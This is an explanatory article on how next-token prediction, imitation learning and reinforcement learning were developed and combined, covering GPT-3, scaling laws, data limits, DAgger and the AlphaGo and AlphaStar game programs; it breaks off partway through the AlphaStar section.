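# Next-token prediction, imitation learning and human feedback: how the training methods behind today's AI systems arose and were combined

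## Three ways to train a model: prediction, imitation and reward

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers set the parameters through training, which for the strongest systems happens in stages. The model first learns to predict a huge body of existing text (pretraining). It then learns to imitate examples of good behaviour (imitation learning, or supervised fine-tuning when the learner is a pretrained language model). Finally, it makes its own attempts and learns from the scores people or programs give them (reinforcement learning, or RL).

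Prediction, imitation and reward all train a model with nearly the same arithmetic. They differ mostly in where the training examples come from and how much each one counts.

### Text as a series of choices

The unit of text is the token, usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, as the appendix of *Definitions* to Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject sets out:

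π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from RL for anything that gives a probability to each possible next action. A chess program is a policy over moves, and a language model is a policy over tokens.

Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to work with, so training uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The loss, the number that training reduces, is −log π(y|x). If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1. The gradient, computed with calculus, contains the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A gradient step changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training consists of a very long run of these steps.

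### One update, different weights

All three methods take a step of this form:

θ ← θ + η · w · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here θ is the set of parameters, η the step size, ∇ the gradient and w a weight. The update makes y more likely after x, in proportion to w. If w is negative, it makes y less likely.

In pretraining, y is text that somebody else wrote, and w is 1. In imitation, y is a demonstration, a recorded example of the wanted behaviour, and w is again 1. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, built a single trainer on this observation. Their data format gives a weight of 1 to each token of ordinary text or a demonstration, and 0 to each token of the prompt before the demonstration, because the model doesn't need to learn to write the user's question. The same trainer also handles answers that the model produced itself, with a weight computed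 from their reward.

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome was. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the model may receive a reward once per episode or at points within it. In a game, an episode is a whole match. For a language model, it is usually one prompt plus one completion, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though a model that uses tools may take many turns before receiving a reward.

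RL fits the same formula. It aims to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all answers of π(y|x) · r(y). Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the average reward is the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) over answers drawn from the model. One can estimate it by drawing answers and scoring them, then take a gradient step on each answer, weighted by its reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a family of such rules, named REINFORCE, moves a network along the gradient of expected reward. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so it can be a game result or a person's judgment.

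Practitioners usually subtract the average reward before multiplying, which leaves the expected step unchanged but makes the steps much less noisy. The result, called the advantage, is how much better or worse this attempt did than the model's typical attempt. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tabulate the methods by their weights, which are 1 for imitation and the advantage for RL. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar expression, with an extra switch that discards unstable updates.

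### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only C is good. The model's parameters are one score per answer. It converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The step size is 1.

One demonstration of C lifts its probability from 0.10 to 0.31 in a single step.

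Under RL the model has to come up with C by itself. Say C earns a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.1. Nine draws in ten produce A or B, with a weight of −0.1. Drawing A raises C's probability from 0.100 to 0.102. Drawing B lowers it to 0.099, because most of the probability B loses goes to A. Drawing C has a weight of 0.9 and raises its probability to 0.28. About a third of the time, ten draws will not include C.

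Averaged over all possible draws, the push from RL is exactly one tenth of the push from a demonstration, because C's probability is one tenth. The same rule holds in a real network with one good answer, so if C started at one in a million, the average push from RL would be a millionth of the push from a demonstration. A thousand attempts would have a 0.1% chance of including C, and when every attempt in a batch fails, each reward equals the average and the model doesn't change. Ten demonstrations at the same step size would raise C's probability from one in a million to more than one half.

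Giving rare successes more weight has limited benefit. Song and colleagues divide the weight of each correct answer by the share of correct answers in the batch. With N attempts per question, the expected training step is then proportional to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, that chance is still about 16 in a million with 16 attempts.

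### The exploration problem

A learner can only reinforce what it happens to try, which RL researchers call the exploration problem. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured it by training models to produce one film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. They ran the experiment on each model, all from Alibaba's open Qwen family, both as released and after some supervised training on the quotation.

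| Model | Chance of the quotation at the start | After RL | Chance after demonstrations | After demonstrations, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The largest model did worst without demonstrations because it never produced the quotation. Even the successful 7B model made no progress for about 40 steps before it improved rapidly.

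The starting chance a model needs depends on the task and the reward, so these figures do not set a universal threshold. When Clay and colleagues repeated the exercise on a competition mathematics problem, a model that began with a 3.9% chance of answering correctly stalled near 10%, though a similar starting chance had been enough for the quotation. They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with partial credit for correct intermediate steps, and the same model reached 92%. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that is vanishingly unlikely in the starting model. That is somewhat stronger than the experiments allow, because the models that succeeded with partial credit began at 0.5% and 3.9%, so the behaviour was already present, though rare. After the researchers had trained the mathematics model away from the right answer, down to 0%, partial credit raised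 its average reward, but the model still never gave the right final answer.

Pretraining is what usually raises a model's rate of good answers above zero. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure how well a model covers the answers in its training data by the share of them that it produces at least N times less often than they occur in the data. If that share is small, and the data contain good answers at a reasonable rate, then drawing on the order of N answers from the model and keeping the best will usually find a good one. They prove that next-token prediction tends to shrink this share, and faster than its loss would suggest. However, prediction cannot provide coverage of a task that is absent from the text. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues for the converse, that efficient exploration is impossible without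 such coverage.

RL on language models often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, even though, by a crude count, it gives the model far less information than pretraining does. Pretraining gives the model the right answer at every token, which is worth up to 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit for an attempt that may run to many thousands of tokens. Beren Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that all of the reward's information concerns the task, whereas most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to it. On this account, RL can make small, precise changes to a strong model but could never teach a language from scratch.

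That seems broadly right, though one part of the argument doesn't fit the shared formula well. Millidge reports that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, and attributes this to the noise from predicting every incidental token. But when rewards are 0 or 1 and no average is subtracted, REINFORCE raises the probability of the same tokens in the same attempts. The difference more likely comes from how recently the model generated the attempts and from the negative weights on failures.

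Either way, the usual order of stages follows. Prediction makes good answers possible, demonstrations make them common, and RL then has something to reinforce.

### Recorded data and the model's own attempts

Demonstrations are efficient, but people still use RL, partly because imitation gives every demonstration a weight of 1, mistakes included. It has no way to give more weight to a better attempt than to a worse one.

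The other part concerns which situations the learner sees. Recorded data contain the situations that the demonstrator reached. In use, the model continues from its own earlier choices, so a small slip can put it in a situation no demonstration covers. A model that slips on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a slip, and its training may not have included any examples of recovery. Li and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift and give the classical worst case, in which the imitator's total error grows with the square of the number of steps. Learning from its own attempts removes the mismatch, because the model trains on the situations it actually gets into. However, this method provides little feedback, often a single number at the end, and requires generating every attempt.

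An older algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") combines elements of each. The student and a stronger teacher share control of an attempt. At every point the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, and the student then trains on that action with a weight of 1. Li and colleagues used DAgger to train models to repair real software faults. Their student of 4 billion parameters resolved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test. The best alternative they trained, which also learned from the student's own attempts under a teacher's guidance, scored 3.9 percentage points lower. The comparison is weaker evidence about RL, because they ran RL on 293 tasks while the DAgger student had 2,338 available.

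### Measuring how far a model has moved

One more quantity recurs throughout the subject. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Suppose training moves the three-answer model from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The divergence of the new model from the old is 1.37, while the divergence of the old from the new is 1.20. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

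Training on recorded data minimises the divergence KL(data‖model), because the log-probability loss differs from it only by a constant that the model cannot affect, as Song and colleagues note. With the data first, the divergence heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something the data contain. But it is an average, so it can hide failures on rare answers. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence improved steadily through training while coverage sometimes got worse.

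RL uses the KL divergence in the other order, as a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference, which is a saved copy of the model from before RL began. Lambert writes the usual objective as average reward minus β · KL(policy‖reference), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, a model can drift far from fluent and sensible text while increasing a reward that only approximates what people want.

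By 2022 developers had used each of these methods on leading systems. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II, first by imitating human players and then through reinforcement learning. OpenAI then used human feedback to train InstructGPT to follow instructions and WebGPT to answer questions by searching the web.

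## Next-token prediction: GPT-3 and its successors

Pretraining needs no labels or ratings, because any text supplies its own right answers. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss has one term per token:

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Developers usually report the average, L/T. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling", count each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these probabilities:

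| Word | Probability, given the words before it | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| boiling | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The total loss is 12.21 and the average is 3.05. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, here 21.1, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 21 equally likely words. More than half of the loss comes from "kettle". If an earlier sentence had mentioned tea and the model had therefore given "kettle" a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would drop to 11.9.

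The same sum also measures compression. With logarithms to base 2, it comes to 17.6 bits for the sentence. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that this is the minimum needed to store the text for somebody who has the same model. A model that predicts text better also compresses it better, and much of the case for prediction as a route to intelligence starts from this equivalence.

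### From fine-tuning to prompting

Researchers first used prediction to prepare networks for other training. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time while keeping a running summary, and then trained them on labelled examples. Systems of this generation still needed an architecture built for each task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

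OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) removed that need. It was a transformer, a network that can draw directly on all the earlier tokens when processing each one, with about 100 million parameters. OpenAI pretrained it once and then fine-tuned the whole network for each task. But such fine-tuning typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, too many to collect for every small job that people do with language.

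OpenAI tried giving GPT-2 (2019), a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tasks written as text for it to continue. The results were mostly poor. GPT-2 correctly answered 4% of Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google. But it could translate a little between French and English, even though OpenAI had tried to filter out other languages and left only 10 megabytes of French in the training data.

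### GPT-3

GPT-3 was a test of whether size would fix this. OpenAI kept nearly the same design and trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The name GPT-3 usually means the largest. The data came from five sources:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (filtered) | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
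| WebText2, pages that Reddit users had linked to | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1, a collection of online books | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2, a second such collection | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

Brown and colleagues cut Common Crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled known good writing and removing near-duplicates. They also drew more heavily on the sources they trusted, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the filtered web pages.

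Brown and colleagues then tested the models without any further training. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only an instruction. The one-shot setting adds one worked example, and the few-shot setting includes as many as fit into the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed in all three settings, and the examples only change the text that it has to continue. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning.

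| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading test) | 45.5% | 45.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% | – |
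| Reversing a word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | – |

The TriviaQA result attracted attention because GPT-3 had no fine-tuning on the task and no search index, while the earlier system had been fine-tuned on the task and used a search index of 21 million documents.

The LAMBADA results suggest that part of in-context learning is identifying the task. The right answer is always a single word that ends the passage, but without examples a language model has no information about this rule, so it spreads probability over many reasonable continuations. One example lowered the score, but several made the pattern clear and raised it sharply. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model also learns anything new from the prompt. They think the ability to translate must come from pretraining, whereas the word puzzles seem more likely to be learned from the prompt, since they are artificial and GPT-3 could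 rarely do them from an instruction alone.

Scores on some tasks barely improved. In ANLI, a model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing scores 33%. All seven smaller models scored about that, and on the hardest round GPT-3 covered a little under half the distance from guessing to the best fine-tuned system. On WiC, where a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's left-to-right design is the cause, since going back over the first passage helps when comparing two. They also noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

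OpenAI had meant to remove the test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead rescored each test using only questions that shared no run of 13 words with the training text. Most scores hardly changed, but the researchers marked the results on two tests, PIQA and Winograd, as possibly inflated.

### Scaling laws

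OpenAI had reasons to expect a larger model to do better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed simple power laws. With ample data, a model of N parameters reaches a loss of

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The loss follows a similar law for data, with an exponent of −0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of −0.050 if the compute is divided well between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. These gains were small for the money required, but they were dependable, and GPT-3 extended the compute trend by another two orders of magnitude with only slight deviations.

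It was harder to decide how to divide the compute between model size and training text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradient. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the total compute is C ≈ 6ND, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, their formula calls for a model about 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Several laboratories built models along these lines. By early 2022 the largest had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, and most of these were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

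This advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They attributed much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the step size during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than if the schedule had been set to end there. This distorted the trade-off between model size and data. Many of their models were also very small.

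Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss as a sum of three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term comes from the model's limited size and the third from its limited data. DeepMind's published constants were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper and found that the constants implied 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods and the model it built had given roughly 20. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, with which the third method also gives roughly 20.

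With these constants one can ask how OpenAI should have spent GPT-3's compute, which was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Replacing D with C/6N in the formula and finding the N that minimises the loss gives this comparison:

| | GPT-3 as trained | Best division of the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 53 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 990 billion |
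| Loss from limited size | 0.059 | 0.090 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Total loss, including E | 2.01 | 1.99 |

By DeepMind's formula, a shortage of data added more than twice as much to GPT-3's loss as a shortage of parameters did. The improvement in total loss from a better balance of the two looks trivial, but a well-proportioned model could have matched GPT-3 with about 40% less compute. It would also have been less than a third of the size, and so much cheaper to run. The exact losses are only illustrative, since the formula's constants describe DeepMind's text and vocabulary rather than OpenAI's.

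DeepMind tested the prediction directly. Its Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3, and it beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects. This is only one pair of large training runs, and Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to include some of the test material. Even so, if size matters most, it is hard to explain why a model a quarter the size of Gopher did better in almost every subject.

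### How much text is left

Training sets have since grown. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports pretraining the larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as GPT-3, and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. Fine-tuning, RL and distillation followed. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, a design known as mixture of experts. If we count only those 49 billion, the 6ND rule gives roughly 31 times GPT-3's compute for pretraining, so data has grown faster than compute. This is partly because a developer trains a model once but pays every time somebody runs it, so it can make sense to train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends.

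Less is public about what the training text contains. GPT-3's sources were listed in a table, but the model card for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) mentions public internet data and licensed datasets without giving amounts.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated passes. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The researchers expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained small models on very large amounts of text. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate and a third of the lower bound.

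Pretraining shows little sign of plateauing so far. In November 2026 OpenAI published the average loss (log-perplexity) of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as support for the title's claim. That seems right, but the sample is all code, and a falling loss doesn't show whether the gain came from more data, more compute or better methods. Developers could face a growing shortage of ordinary prose and still be lowering the loss by other means.

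*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) treats the shortage of text as local, since general web text is plentiful while text in a particular language or specialism may be scarce. A developer can repeat the scarce text, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia, though the model learns less from each further pass. Developers can also add synthetic text, or use good text in a second language to replace some of what is missing in the first. The paper's own contribution is a formula for predicting a model's loss when part of its training mixture is repeated. Together, these findings suggest that running short of human text would make progress gradually harder, but they do not identify a date when progress would stop.

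### Does predicting text require understanding it?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI released its loss figures, Pachocki (2026) says that most other techniques in modern AI are ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.
2. The true probabilities depend on whatever produced the text. The number after "48 plus 76 is" depends on arithmetic, and a character's next line depends on what that character knows and wants.
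3. Varied text contains too many such cases to memorise. Past a certain point, a model can lower its loss only by working the answers out.
4. Training on enough text does in fact find ways of working them out.
5. A model that can do this across enough subjects has a general understanding of the world.

The first premise is a mathematical fact, and few people would dispute the second. The weak part of the argument is the phrase "past a certain point". The loss is an average over all tokens, and crude statistics about which words occur together are enough to predict many of them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a real inference, and that making the inference would raise the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss would fall by 0.002. On Kaplan and colleagues' figures, doubling the size of a model whose loss is 2 lowers the loss by about 0.1. Because a model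 could improve for a long time without making the inference, a low average loss doesn't prove that it understands.

The usual reply is that once a model has learned the crude patterns, more and more of the remaining loss comes from the difficult tokens, so further progress depends on predicting those better. GPT-3's arithmetic fits this fairly well. The 13-billion-parameter model solved only about half of two-digit additions, while the 175-billion-parameter model solved all of them and 80.2% of three-digit additions, even though the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Memorization cannot explain this, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculating a sum rather than recalling it.

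GPT-3 answered only about a quarter of four-digit sums correctly, and about a tenth of five-digit sums. A person who has learned column addition may take longer to add longer numbers, but the same method still works. GPT-3 had evidently learned more than a table of answers, but not the general procedure. It did have to give each answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger on capability but harder to interpret. DeepSeek-AI found that the base version of V4-Pro, which has only been pretrained, beat the company's earlier base models across reasoning, coding and general knowledge, which supports the fourth premise. Finished systems are weaker evidence, because when one solves a hard problem, we can't tell how much next-token prediction contributed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining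 loss leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

GPT-3's ability to add is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models contain only surface statistics, and later models make that claim even harder to defend. But the evidence doesn't fully support the fifth premise either, because GPT-3 did no better than chance when asked to compare two uses of a word. Prediction seems to produce many real but uneven abilities, and the loss alone doesn't show which ones a model has.

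### What prediction leaves out

A base model continues a request as if it were the beginning of a document. On the web, the line "Explain photosynthesis to a child" might well come from a list of essay topics, in which case a good continuation is another topic. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening of a news story, it often continued the line as if it were a tweet and added replies. When they put three complete news articles before a new headline, it wrote articles of about 200 words that readers told apart from real ones only 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. GPT-3 could already write such articles, and the examples made an article the likely continuation. OpenAI later trained models to respond to a request without examples, and people preferred their responses to GPT-3's.

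A model trained to predict text also learns the errors that are common in it. If more pages repeat a superstition about broken mirrors than correct it, the model gets a lower loss by predicting the superstition. Stephanie Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods, and in 2021 they built a test for them, TruthfulQA, on which larger models tended to do worse.

Hoffmann and colleagues, however, found that better pretraining can make a model more truthful. Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA without examples, while Gopher scored 29.5%. With ten examples in the prompt, Chinchilla reached 66.7%. The examples did not change its parameters, which suggests that it often had the information for a true answer but gave a false one because the false one was the likelier continuation. Better prediction did not make its text less toxic. In 25,000 samples from each model, an automatic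 classifier gave Chinchilla's text an average toxicity score of 0.087 and Gopher's 0.081.

Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3's training objective gave every token the same weight, regardless of its importance. They also thought that a useful assistant might be better understood as acting towards goals. They expected pure prediction to reach its limits and suggested, among other remedies, learning the objective from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

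## Imitating humans before reinforcement learning: AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Minecraft

By the time Brown and colleagues suggested following prediction with reinforcement learning, DeepMind had already trained game-playing programs that way. Its Go program AlphaGo and its StarCraft program AlphaStar both first learned to predict what human players would do, then became stronger through reinforcement learning.

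Researchers call the predictive stage behaviour cloning. The model trains on situations paired with the actions a demonstrator took in them, using the same loss as in pretraining but predicting actions instead of tokens.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. In practice, the two differ in their data. Pretraining text comes from people writing for all sorts of purposes, while a demonstration comes from somebody doing the task that the model is supposed to learn. A demonstration must also include a record of the actions. In text, the words are the actions, so they are already recorded, but a video taken from a moving car doesn't include the angle of the steering wheel.

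Actions also change what happens next. A car that turns too early ends up on a different piece of road, perhaps one that no demonstrator drove on.

### How small errors compound

Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 output units, each standing for a steering direction. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving, it could follow a road at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But as Pomerleau points out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording has no examples of getting back there. He shifted each camera image sideways in software to produce 14 extra images in which the van appeared off-centre,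 each with a corrected steering direction.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad the problem can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and an imitator makes an error with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the expert reaches. An error at any step can ruin all the steps that follow, of which there are at most T. The imitator's total penalty can therefore exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

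With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10, out of a possible 100. In the worst case, where the imitator never recovers from its first error, it has a 9.5% chance of making one within 100 steps and loses 4.9 steps on average. If it lost only the steps on which errors occurred, the average loss would be εT, or 0.1 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles that loss to 0.2 steps, but raises the loss without recovery from 4.9 steps to 18.8.

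DAgger is designed to achieve the lower figure by having the expert also label the situations that the learner reaches. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) retrained the policy after each round on all the data collected so far, which came to include the learner's typical mistakes and how the expert would recover from them. They tested the method on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

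DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most about uεT, where u is the most that a single error can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a step or so, u is about 1 and the example's bound is 0.1. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u is close to T and the bound is again about εT². The ε here is also slightly different, because it measures errors in the situations that the learner reaches, which may be harder to get right. DAgger also needs an expert to be available throughout training.

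### A weaker worry for models trained on log-probability

For many years the εT² result was the standard argument against plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the result is too pessimistic for models trained with the log-probability loss. The classical analysis keeps ε fixed as the task gets longer, even though a longer demonstration also contains more of the expert's choices. If the same parameters choose the action at every step, as they do in a transformer, all those choices help train them.

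Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model is capable of representing the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task affects the bound only through R. If each of 100 steps is worth up to 1, the model can represent a million policies, δ is 0.05 and there are 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 1.4. At 200 steps it doubles to 2.8, while the classical bound would quadruple. A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so these figures only illustrate the scaling. They also cloned agents that walked a simulated robot or played an Atari game, over tasks of different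 lengths. After they adjusted for the larger rewards available in longer tasks, the gap between imitator and expert didn't grow with length.

Both conditions matter, though. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length when the expert varies. DAgger doesn't help in that worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues drop the other condition, that the model can represent the expert, and find that errors grow with length again. They prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each step can avoid this entirely.

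Imitation is harder for robots because a model can reproduce an expert's choice of token exactly, while its choice of steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out on their own, if the imitator is a smooth function that gives one action for each situation. In their simulation of a deliberately difficult system, a policy that did nothing eventually stayed closer to the target than any trained policy. The trained policies did better when they committed to four or eight actions at a time, a common practice in robotics called action chunking.

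Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works well if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. Pomerleau's shifted images served a similar purpose by showing the network positions the driver had avoided.

These results imply that compounding errors are a serious problem for a robot arm and a smaller one for a language model. A game like StarCraft falls between the two, because most of its actions are discrete but its demonstrations come from thousands of people with different habits.

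### AlphaGo

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict the moves of expert Go players, then refined it with RL. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible continuations with a tree search, using the policy network to guide which moves it examined and the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

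AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. These matches showed that imitation followed by RL could produce a world-class player, but they couldn't show how much the human games had contributed.

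### AlphaStar: learning from replays

DeepMind measured that contribution in StarCraft II, a real-time war game for two players. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's buildings, but sees only what their own units can see. A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. To keep the contest fair, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map, as people do.

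Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, began with 971,000 replays of matches between human players in the top 22%. They trained one imitator for each of the game's three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Each network received the current situation and a summary of the human player's strategy in that match. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and everything the player had made by the end. One time in ten the researchers left the summary blank, so that the network also learned to play without one.

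They then fine-tuned the imitators on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, close to the top of the scale. In matches between two Protoss players, this raised the imitators' win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

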